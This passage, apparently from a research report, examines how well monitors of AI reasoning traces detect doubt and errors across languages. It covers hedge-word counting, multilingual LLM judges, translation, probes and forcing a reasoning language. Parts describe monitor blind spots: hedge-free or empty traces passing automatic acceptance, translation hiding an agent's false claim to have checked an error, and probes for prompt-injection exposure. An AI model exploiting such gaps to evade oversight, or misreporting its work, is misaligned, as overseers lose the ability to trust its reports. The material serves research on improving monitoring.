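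A program could look for all four spellings at any position, but in a calculation it would also find *altmış* ("sixty") and *yetmiş* ("seventy"), neither of which marks hearsay. A morphological analyser, which splits words into stems and endings, could exclude the numbers. But *-mIş* also has other grammatical uses. *Gelmişti* normally means "had come", and *pişmiş yemek* means "cooked food". To distinguish these uses from hearsay or inference, the program has to consider the sentence.

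Even a correctly identified *-mIş* is not a reliable sign of doubt, because an evidential marks the source of a claim. SELFDOUBT's English seeds have the same weakness. "Reportedly" marks a source, and "apparently" can too, but the program counts both as doubt.

### What new dictionaries would fix

A developer could reply that the method isn't limited to English. SELFDOUBT's default embedding model, bge-m3, is multilingual, so it should place 可能 near "possibly" and 检查 near "check". A new dictionary needs only 90 traces, and nobody has to mark the answers. Dictionaries also seem to transfer well between topics. When Pandey and colleagues built them from traces on a different set of reasoning problems, the average AUROC, excluding Gemini, fell by only 0.003.

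This is a good reply for languages that express doubt in separate words. German, Spanish and Turkish adverbs would be easy to add, and Chinese adverbs would only require adding a segmenter too. In traces that mix Chinese and English, the program could search for words of doubt in both languages at once if it handles the boundary between them.

But the published method does not yet do this. Its prompts ask for English words, and its seeds and three tests are all in English. Nobody has shown that English seeds can sort Chinese phrases correctly. The cut-offs are a particular concern because the embedding model may give two words less similar numbers when they come from different languages. Even in English, multiplying the cut-offs by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 changed the HVR's AUROC by up to 0.126. The full score changed by only 0.025, because stated confidence made up for some of the errors.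 But stated confidence cannot make up for errors in traces that the program accepts because they have no hedges.

New dictionaries would also leave these problems:

- **Endings and ambiguous words.** A list of phrases cannot cover every verb with *-mIş* or resolve ambiguous words such as the German *wohl*.
- **Different habits.** If a model hedges by default in Japanese, few Japanese traces will be hedge-free, and an average taken from English traces will make ordinary Japanese ones look doubtful. The program therefore needs separate averages for each language as well as separate words.
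- **The value of checking.** SELFDOUBT gives verification words the same weight in every language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) links a series of deductions and checks to higher accuracy in Chinese traces, and lists this among the features that overlap least between languages. The right weight for a check may therefore vary too.

A simpler precaution is to identify the trace's language first and turn off automatic acceptance when the program has no word list for that language. The program could still use trace length and stated confidence, which together performed almost as well as SELFDOUBT in English. This combination needs no word list, but a developer would have to measure typical trace lengths again for each language.

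### How well English hedges track error

All these repairs are meant to make the method work as well in other languages as it does in English, where words of doubt give some information about errors. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) found that expressions of uncertainty in traces predicted wrong answers better than expressions of confidence predicted right ones.

Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether "wait" responds to mistakes. They gave a model the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. In the OLMo-3 base model, it appeared after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a better signal of errors, but it also produced more false alarms. If one opening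 in ten contained an error, 21% of the openings followed by "wait" would contain one in the base model, and 24% in the trained model.

The frequency of "wait" also depends on the sampling temperature. The trained model wrote it about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps the model's own probabilities, and 76.5 times at 0.6, which favours the most likely words. A threshold set for one temperature would not work at the other.

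Kim and colleagues also found many false alarms among doubts that models raised without any visible error. GPT-5 judged that the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases, on average across four models. The share ranged from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

#### Doubt after the answer has settled

A model may hedge even after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its eventual answer. After that sentence, the answer hardly changed. Gemma-4-26B typically reached this point 13% to 23% of the way through its trace, and GPT-OSS-20B reached it 43% to 68% of the way through.

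The researchers then checked how often sentences opened with words such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" before and after this point. In all three models, the two distributions were largely similar. *Oops, Wait* (2026) describes two uses of "wait" that a program counting single words treats alike. Before the jump, the word usually introduces a new line of thought, as in "Wait, but in this case", while afterwards it tends to introduce a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

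Scalena and colleagues tracked when a model settled on an answer, but not whether the answer was right. A model can settle on a wrong answer early and then express doubts that would be a useful warning. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against counting words of doubt to measure ongoing indecision than against SELFDOUBT, which uses hedges to predict errors.

#### Errors without a hedge

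Training can remove hedges without removing mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. They did not run SELFDOUBT on the fine-tuned models, but its first rule would wrongly accept answers from a model that makes more mistakes and writes fewer hedges. An empty trace would also pass because it contains no hedges, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra more often produce empty or nearly empty traces.

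Final answers are an even weaker source of warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered about two-thirds of the incomplete questions instead of asking for clarification or declining to answer.

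Human raters found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Because people judged the wording, gaps in a word list cannot explain this result.

In this test, 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 3.9% of the answers that followed hedge-free traces in SELFDOUBT. The comparison is imperfect because the models in this test had their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and the raters judged answers rather than traces. The raters also grouped "likely" with plain statements, whereas SELFDOUBT counts it as a hedge. Still, for an operator who can see only the final answer, a lack of hedges is not enough reason to accept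 it.

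## Monitors that use a language model or a translation

A language model that can read Chinese or Turkish doesn't need a list of hedging words, so it can avoid many of the mistakes that a word-counting program makes. An operator can give it the trace as written or translate the trace into English first. A third design uses a probe to read the activations of the model that wrote the trace, instead of the text.

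| Design | Input | Output | How a doubt can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the original | The trace, the question and instructions | A verdict or score, often with a short reason | The monitor misreads the language or judges it by a different standard |
| Translation first | An English version of the trace | The same | The translator drops or changes a marker of doubt before the monitor sees it |
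| Probe | Activations from the model under study | A probability, such as the chance that the answer is wrong | A pattern or alarm threshold learned from English does not fit the other language |

### Reading the trace in its original language

A *judge* is a language model that scores another model's text. Researchers test a judge across languages by giving it the same content in each language and checking whether its verdict changes.

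Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. The instructions were in English and named the language of the text. In one version of the test, the models judged each answer correct or incorrect. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them.

They measured the agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa:

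κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the verdicts always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, but kappa can be low even when verdicts usually agree if the judge accepts nearly everything. On questions about a short passage, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. With that acceptance rate, the verdicts in two languages would match 95.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96.1% of the time.

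The disagreement was much greater on school mathematics, the task most like a reasoning trace. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Matching verdicts between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75.9% | 0.26 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 0.19 | 69% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 56.3% | 0.19 | 60% |
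| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

Even GPT-4o would thus give different verdicts in two languages for about a fifth of these answers. Aya-Expanse, which its developer trained for multilingual use, was no more consistent than the others. Consistency was worst in languages with little training text, such as Telugu. It was also usually lower when the judge had to give a grade from 1 to 5. For instance, Aya-Expanse's kappa on mathematics fell from 0.19 to 0.03. A monitor that returns yes or no may therefore be more stable than one that returns a score.

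These judges are old by late-2026 standards. The test also used only correct answers, so it measures how often a judge raises a false alarm in each language but not how often it misses a real error.

Comparisons with human judges point to similar weaknesses. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation that included several Indian languages. Average agreement between people and the model (kappa) was 0.49 when the model chose between two texts, but 0.31 when it assessed only one. Agreement was especially low for Bengali in both cases. The 0.31 figure is more relevant to trace monitors, which normally have to assess a single trace.

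#### Choosing the language of the instructions

Writing a judge's instructions in the language of the trace is one way to try to make it more reliable, but the effect depends on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested this and other strategies with four judges in 27 languages, collecting 1.07 million scores. Instructions in the target language raised some judges' scores and lowered others', although the content stayed the same. Averaging over the judges hid these shifts. A strategy that helps one monitor could therefore harm another, so an operator would need to test it on the monitor in use.

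Another option is to give the judge the same content in several languages and take a majority vote. Fu and Liu found that an ensemble improved consistency, but *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found multilingual voting unstable. On two of its benchmarks, the vote did much worse than a single judgement. Repeated votes in one language made little difference. The paper's own method, which encourages a judge to reach the same verdict on equivalent texts in different languages, improved both consistency and accuracy. Tests of multilingual judges need to measure both, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in every language.

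#### Text that switches languages

Safety classifiers, models that flag harmful text, provide some evidence on mixed languages. *PolyGuard* (2025) compares several of them using F1, a score that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, Llama Guard 2 scored 77.5 in English and 65.9 when the prompts switched between languages. Most other classifiers also did considerably worse on the mixed prompts, but Llama Guard 3 did not.

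On a second dataset, Llama Guard 2 scored lower on full translations than on code-switched text. It scored 60.8 on the English text, 51.7 on the translations and 59.2 on the code-switched versions. The English words left in the mixed text may have helped. These scores are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would find doubt in a mixed trace, because a harmful request often contains several revealing words, while a doubt can depend on a single adverb or verb ending.

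#### Explaining a verdict in English

Many judges return a short reason with their verdict, and an English-speaking reviewer will want that reason in English. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) found that, across three tasks, five languages and two model families, the evidence models cited reflected their decisions less faithfully when they explained themselves in English instead of the language of the input. Removing the cited passages changed the decision less, and keeping only those passages preserved it less well. This could happen even when accuracy stayed the same.

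A monitor could thus correctly flag a serious doubt in a Turkish trace but point the reviewer to a sentence that had little influence on its verdict. The paper recommends treating English explanations as summaries for communication, not as faithful records of the decision.

### Translating the trace into English first

Translation lets an operator use a monitor that works well in English, but the translator has to decide what to do with markers that English lacks. Suppose a model reads the log of another AI agent and writes *Ajan hatayı görmüş*. The verb *gör-müş* consists of "see" and the ending for something the speaker did not witness. A translator could choose any of these English versions:

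| Translation | What reaches the monitor |
|---|---|
| The agent saw the error. | A plain fact, with no sign that the model only inferred it or heard about it |
| The agent apparently saw the error. | A hedge, even if the model considers the log conclusive |
| I hear that the agent saw the error. | A report, although the model worked it out from the log |

All three are reasonable translations of the sentence by itself. Only the surrounding text can show whether the model inferred the event or was told about it, so a translator working sentence by sentence may have to guess. The first translation could hide misconduct if the model later writes that it checked the error itself. The second could trigger a monitor that counts "apparently" as a sign of doubt.

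Translators of fiction face the same problem. Üzüm, Demir and Polat (2023), in *The Appearance of Turkish Grammatical Evidentials in Fictional Narratives*, studied how English translations of Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red* treat these markers. According to the paper's Turkish abstract, the translations sometimes lost both the indirectness of inferences marked with *-mIş* and the uncertainty that came with it. In some passages based on oral tradition or second-hand reports, the translations instead rendered the same ending with an added phrase such as "I have heard tell", which made the source explicit.

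A language model can also fail to supply an evidential when the target language needs one. In *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025), researchers asked two models to translate sentences such as "My mother is lonely" and "My mother is cold" into Japanese. Japanese speakers do not normally state another person's feelings as plain fact, and use forms such as "seems lonely" instead. Llama 3 very rarely used an evidential, and most of its translations were ungrammatical. Weblab, which is generally much weaker in Japanese, used evidentials fairly often. A model that is good at a language overall may therefore still handle its evidentials poorly. The test used translation from English into Japanese, so it is most relevant to operators who translate English traces for Japanese reviewers.

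#### Modal verbs

Translation can lose distinctions between modal verbs even when the languages are closely related. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) examines 500 pairs of different English sentences, each pair with the same German translation. One pair differed in whether the prospects for the year "could" or "might" be better. The German used *können*, which can express either ability or possibility, for both.

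A monitor that receives English translations of German traces would face the reverse problem. *Das Programm kann die Datei löschen* can mean that the program is able to delete the file or that it might do so. The first reading is about the program's permissions, while the second expresses uncertainty about what will happen. If the translator picks the wrong one, the monitor receives a fluent sentence that doesn't show the original was ambiguous.

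The 2019 paper reduces such losses by favouring translations from which a reader could recover the original sentence. This also improved a standard measure of translation quality. An operator could apply this idea by translating the English back and comparing the verbs. "The agent saw the error" would probably return to Turkish as *gördü*, with the direct ending, so the operator could see that the English had lost the meaning of the ending in the original *görmüş*. But this check would flag many harmless changes of wording, so the operator would have to look specifically at the markers.

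Machine translation had difficulty with modality long before language models. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015) cites work on the problem from 1994. The paper's system labelled modality and negation in its training sentences so that the translator could learn to treat them as part of the meaning.

#### Traces that Zhao and colleagues translated and swapped

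Zhao and colleagues tested how much of a trace's content remains useful after translation. They used Google Translate to translate R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces for school mathematics problems into English, then swapped them between languages. For example, the model might receive a problem in Chinese, followed by an English translation of the trace it had written for the Telugu version. It then had to answer without further reasoning.

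When Zhao and colleagues swapped untranslated traces, such as the Chinese and Telugu ones, the traces differed in quality, and translation did not remove those differences. Traces from languages with plenty of training text still generally helped with problems in languages with little, and the reverse swap still lowered accuracy. A translation can therefore preserve both a trace's useful steps and its mistakes, which is encouraging for a monitor that looks for reasoning errors.

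Swahili and Telugu traces usually led to more correct answers when translated into English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is better at using reasoning written in English, even when the meaning is the same. But Google Translate may also have made some unclear sentences clearer. That would help the model solve the problem while hiding from a monitor how confused the original was.

When given its original Swahili traces, the model also got more problems right if the problems were in English (33%) than if they were in Swahili (26%). An operator who translates a trace should therefore test whether the monitor does better with the original question or a translated one.

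The experiment did not measure whether the translation kept markers of doubt such as "probably". Zhao and colleagues scored only the final answer, which depends on the numbers and operations in the trace. The model would most likely have given the same answers even if the translation had dropped every such marker.

### Probes trained on English

A probe trained on English relies on the same pattern of activations appearing when the model works in another language. It does not depend on how *görmüş* is translated.

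Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B give short answers to factual questions in six languages, with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its marks matched those of native speakers in 90.3% of a sample. The probe calculates

p = σ(v · h + b)

Here *h* is a weighted average of the activations from all layers, and the probe learns those weights along with *v* and *b*. The function σ turns the result into a probability.

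The table shows how well probes trained only on English separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC at the end of each answer.

| Model and questions | English | French | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general questions | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
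| Llama-3.1-8B, general questions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The English probes remained useful in every language, though a probe trained on the target language usually did better. The largest gap was 0.16, for Llama's answers to general questions in Japanese. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed the middle layers from a probe trained on French, the probe became worse at judging answers in the other languages. Earlier research had found that these layers represent meaning in a way several languages share, which may be why the probes transfer between languages.

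#### Thresholds that do not transfer

A probe can rank answers well in a new language and still give misleading probabilities. For Llama's answers to general questions, the English probe had a calibration error of 0.13 in English, 0.52 in Russian and 0.68 in Japanese. Only 14% of the Japanese answers were right, so most of the 0.68 error must come from probabilities that were too high. If an operator sent a reviewer only the answers that the probe gave less than a 50% chance of being right, many wrong Japanese answers would go unreviewed.

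Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was similarly accurate. Llama's accuracy on general questions was 38% in English, far higher than in Japanese. An operator could correct the probe's probabilities with some marked answers from each language, without training a new one.

A simpler measure, the average probability that Qwen assigned to the words of its own answer, may also be enough. On Qwen's answers to general questions in Japanese, this measure had an AUROC of 0.81 without any training, compared with 0.64 for a probe trained on French. But it was badly calibrated, so it too would need a threshold for each language.

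#### Mixed Hindi and English

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi passages and questions with English words from a dictionary. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered the questions. Probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi had 0.94 to 0.99. The Hindi probes may have done better because the Hinglish text kept the Hindi grammar and many of the Hindi words.

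These scores probably overstate how well such a probe would work. Probes trained on English scored higher when tested on Hinglish than when tested on English, which suggests that the Hinglish answers were easier to sort. Mistral-7B got less than 1% of its Hinglish answers right, so the probe's score for that model depends on very few correct examples. Singh also marked an answer right only if enough of its words matched a reference answer. A correct answer in the wrong language would fail that test, and a probe could then score well partly by detecting the language of the answer.

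#### Languages with less training text

Larger drops appear in languages that the models handle poorly. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) presents a more complex detector that follows activations through all the layers to tell correct answers from made-up ones. The paper applies it to a set of English questions and their translations. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic.

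Alvi and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained the detector separately for each language, so the result is not firm evidence that an English detector transfers to Amharic. It does suggest that the activations are a weaker guide in a language where the model has little knowledge. If so, a probe would be least reliable in those languages, where the model's answers also most need checking.

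### One detector for several languages

No known study has run the same doubt detector on matched reasoning traces in several languages. Two experiments come close. One used matched traces but looked for something other than doubt, and the other studied expressions of doubt in short answers.

The first study, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), tested probes on an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. The probes detect whether the agent has read a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in a document or message. The researchers translated the tasks and tool content into Chinese and kept everything else the same. With Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.975 on English traces and 0.940 on Chinese ones. A probe trained on both languages reached 0.972 on English and 0.981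 on Chinese.

Although the tasks were matched, the traces sometimes differed because the agent took a different path in Chinese. In about 12% of the 23,654 pairs of decision points, the agent had encountered the hostile instruction in only one of the two languages. Comparing how much doubt a detector finds in each language would present the same problem, since a model may be more certain of an answer in English than in Chinese. Different scores in the two languages could then both be correct.

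In the second experiment, Terranova and colleagues built a program that estimates how confident phrases in seven languages sound. For each new phrase, it finds the most similar phrases that native speakers have already rated and averages those ratings, giving more weight to closer matches. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates differed from the native speakers' ratings by 0.075 on average. The error ranged from 0.063 in Hindi to 0.086 in Italian, with English at 0.075. A fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a much larger average error of 0.183 on the same task.

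This program used rated examples from all seven languages, so its results do not show that a detector built on English would work in the others. Terranova and colleagues also warn that the program's measure of similarity may be biased towards English meanings. The phrases came from one-sentence answers, in which the hedge applies to the answer. In a long trace, a detector would also have to work out whether a hedge concerns the final result or an idea that the model has already dropped.

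## Requiring a model to reason in one language

An operator could avoid many of these difficulties by requiring the model to write its whole trace in a language the monitor reads well. That could be English, which most monitors handle best, or the user's language, so that the user can check the reasoning. Both choices have drawbacks, and a trace in the required language may not show where the model was uncertain.

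### Instructions and prefixes

The simplest method is to request the language in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a sentence such as *Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch* ("Please always think in German"). They compared this with a prefix, where the operator writes the first words of the trace in the required language and the model continues from there. A language model generates each word based on the text so far, so a trace that opens in Bengali is likely to continue in Bengali. Using a prefix requires control over the start of the trace, which users of a hosted model may not have.

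The table shows results on multiple-choice questions from a translated MMLU exam. Compliance is the share of the trace written in the question's language. Each arrow points from the result with an instruction to the result with a prefix.

| Model | Bengali compliance | Bengali accuracy | Yoruba compliance | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2% → 94% | 56% → 34% | 9% → 75% | 31% → 23% |
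| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17% → 91% | 54% → 49% | 20% → 94% | 28% → 25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1% → 91% | 51% → 62% | 9% → 94% | 40% → 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% → 85% | 51% → 65% | 5% → 91% | 33% → 31% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a prefix enforces the language but often reduces accuracy. All four models did worse with the prefix in Yoruba, although some were already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two did much better in Bengali. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's accuracy rose in eight of the 14 languages other than English, fell in four and stayed the same in two.

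The loss of accuracy is clearer on hard problems. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in 11 languages. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a prefix raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9% on AIME competition problems, while accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Accuracy also fell on graduate-level science questions, from 40.3% to 33.4%, but rose slightly on grade-school mathematics, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Skywork-OR1-32B had higher accuracy on the AIME problems but lost more of it, falling from 44.8% to 29.6%.

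Qi and colleagues describe requiring a model to reason in one language as a trade-off between accurate answers and traces that users can read. An instruction alone may achieve neither. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was given Japanese AIME problems and told to think in Japanese, a language detector labelled 80% of the output as Chinese and 9% as Japanese. Shafique and Marchisio found that compliance can collapse from one level of difficulty to the next, so an operator who relies on instructions also has to check that the model follows them on hard problems.

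A prefix can be as short as one word. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used prefixes such as "Okay," for English and "D'accord," for French. With these prefixes, its model always reasoned in the user's language in ten languages, though not in Swahili, and lost little accuracy.

### Blocking other scripts

A stricter method intervenes at every word. Mingyang Wang and colleagues, whose entropy measurements tracked language mixing, removed all vocabulary items in unwanted scripts before the model converted its scores *z* to probabilities:

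p(i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

When an operator blocks some words, the probabilities of the remaining words rise in proportion so that they still add up to 100%. Suppose a model would choose an English word with 60% probability, a Hindi word with 30% and a Chinese word with 10%. If the operator blocks Latin script, the Hindi word's probability rises to 75% and the Chinese word's to 25%. If the operator allows only Devanagari, the model has to write the Hindi word.

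A rule that allows only Latin script controls the script of a model's reasoning but not its language, so the model can still reason in French, or even in Hindi spelled in Latin letters. Blocking French tokens would damage the model's English, because the two languages share many tokens.

The next table shows accuracy on Hindi versions of the puzzles about knights and knaves.

| Model | No restriction | Devanagari only | Latin only | Relative gain with Latin |
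|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 33% | 3% | 71% | 115% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39% | 5% | 60% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32% | 6% | 46% | 44% |

Mingyang Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason better in the scripts that dominate their training data, and that reasoning in Latin or Chinese script helps them answer questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The Latin results support this for all three languages, but the Chinese results are mixed. On Japanese puzzles, restricting models to Japanese script hardly changed accuracy, while allowing only Chinese characters made two of the three models worse. On Arabic puzzles, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did best when restricted to Arabic and Chinese script, scoring 81% compared with 35% without restriction.

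The very low Hindi scores do not prove that these models cannot reason in Hindi, because the block itself may do harm. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a Hindi prefix raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 65% to 75%, with 73% of the trace in Hindi. That test used different questions, but it also used a different method. After a prefix, the model can still write an English term where needed, whereas a block forces it to use another word each time. The same concern about harm arose when researchers barred switching on MATH500 and Gaokao questions.

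### Fine-tuning on traces in the required language

Fine-tuning changes which language the model tends to reason in, so the operator does not have to intervene in each trace. Qi and colleagues took mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, had GPT-4o-mini translate them, and trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The share of traces in the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and to about 80% for Japanese. Accuracy fell on every set of questions. Training on 250 examples recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, and in some tests the model used the requested language less consistently than with 100.

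Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, got more encouraging results by training models on 1,000 translated traces per language. They compared these models with one trained on 20,000 English traces, and made all of them reason in the language of the question. In Telugu, the translated traces raised accuracy from 3.3% to 15.3% on AIME problems and from 15.5% to 34.0% on a broader exam. In French, the model trained on English traces did slightly better on AIME, scoring 31.0% compared to 29.0%.

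The two studies use different baselines, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Qi and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the original model, which often reasoned in a language other than the one it was told to use. Barua and colleagues compared models that were all reasoning in Telugu. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's Telugu reasoning but still leave it less accurate than English reasoning would be.

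Barua and colleagues also tried training on traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written directly in the required language. These mostly worked less well than translations, particularly in Chinese and French. But translations may have a drawback for monitoring, because if the translator drops a marker of doubt, the model learns from an example without one.

### Rewarding a consistent language

Developers can also add the thinking language to the reward in reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that model's training included this term:

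language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

A trace with 900 Chinese words out of 1,000 gets a score of 0.9 if the target is Chinese. The developers added this score to the rest of the reward. They report that performance fell slightly, which they accepted because people prefer the more readable traces. In their comparison, coding scores fell and mathematics scores stayed about the same.

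Other designs weigh language and correctness differently. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns the full reward only if both the trace and the answer are in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers a small language bonus. The table compares well-formed responses without repetition, assuming that a correct answer earns 1 point in DeepSeek's scheme and that each trace is entirely in one language.

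| Response | *DeepSeek-R1* | *R3S* | Zhijun Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, target language | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, other language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, target language | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, other language | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first scheme, a wrong answer with a Chinese trace earns the same reward as a correct answer with an English trace. In the second, the wrong answer earns more. The third always rewards a correct answer more than a wrong one, but the bonus gives the model only a weak incentive to change its language.

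Without a language reward, models can drift far from the user's language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that after training that rewarded only correctness, 0.3% of the words in a model's responses to Korean problems were Korean. Three interventions, including two forms of language reward, raised the share to between 82% and 88%. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small model trained without the language reward answered everything in English and was more accurate than the version trained with it.

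A language reward may not apply to the reasoning trace. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a method for training medical models in 13 languages, whose language reward applies to the final answer. Such a reward does not directly help someone monitoring traces.

#### A comparison of methods

Zhijun Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on competition mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The first three rows of the table use Qwen3-8B as its developer trained it, and the others use versions the researchers trained from the base model. The figures are averages over the five languages.

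| Method | Steps in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 7% | 24% |
| Instruction | 11% | 25% |
| Prefix | 95% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning | 89% | 25% |
| Reward for correctness only | 7% | 40% |
| Reward for correctness and language | 98% | 32% |
| Gradual increase in the target language | 98% | 38% |

The usual language reward lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone. The gradual method recovered most of this loss. It starts by fine-tuning on English traces in which 30% of the steps have been translated into the target language. Reinforcement learning then gives the bonus to traces with at least 10% of their steps in that language. Each time 90% of the correct, well-formed responses meet the threshold, training raises it by 10 points, up to 95%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, was as accurate with this method as when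 only correctness was rewarded.

Some failures don't show up in the averages. After fine-tuning, the 8B model wrote 99% of the steps in its Japanese traces in Japanese but got only 9.8% of the problems right. Zhijun Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cause severe repetition in some languages, including Japanese for the smaller model. *LANG* (2026), which uses hints in several languages during training, also reports almost perfect language consistency, with better results than an ordinary language reward.

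### English or the user's language

The main argument for requiring English traces is that models answer more accurately when they reason in English. Barua and colleagues gave models questions in nine other languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, switching from English to the question's language lowered accuracy on AIME problems by an average of 28.8 percentage points. After the switch, its accuracy in each of the nine languages was no higher than that of the 7B version working entirely in English.

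More multilingual pretraining narrows the gap. The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on English traces. This model's pretraining covered 119 languages and dialects.

| Question's language | MATH500, English trace | MATH500, native trace | AIME, English trace | AIME, native trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 31.0% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
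| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% | 24.7% | 0.3% |

This comparison favours English because the fine-tuning data was in English, but English still had an advantage when the researchers used Telugu traces instead. Barua and colleagues link the gap to the length of the reasoning chain, and found cases where reasoning in the native language did better. This is consistent with the two prefix studies, which found little or no loss on easier questions.

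Reasoning in English can introduce errors of its own when the model mistranslates the question. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether mistranslation was to blame for the questions QwQ-32B got wrong when reasoning in English. On grade-school mathematics, mistranslation explained 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On graduate-level science, it explained between 33% and 44%. These are shares of the wrong answers only, so English reasoning could still be more accurate overall. The judge also had to decide whether native-language reasoning would have avoided the error, which is harder than spotting a mistranslation.

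Mistranslations are particularly hard for an English monitor to detect. If a model misreads a Swahili question and then carefully solves the wrong problem, its English trace may show no doubt or faulty steps. The monitor can catch the error only by comparing the trace with the original question, which requires understanding Swahili.

The other argument for native-language traces is that users can inspect them. This is plausible, but Qi and colleagues note that they assumed it without testing it with users. A user may be able to read a long mathematical trace but not tell whether it is right. Native-language traces may also be more closely tied to the answer. In several tests, models depended on their traces more outside English, though those traces were not always good arguments.

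Requiring native-language reasoning by default isn't justified for long problems in low-resource languages, because it reduced accuracy too much in these tests. The case for requiring it is much stronger for short questions or those where local wording matters. These studies used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the tradeoff could be different for the leading models of late 2026.

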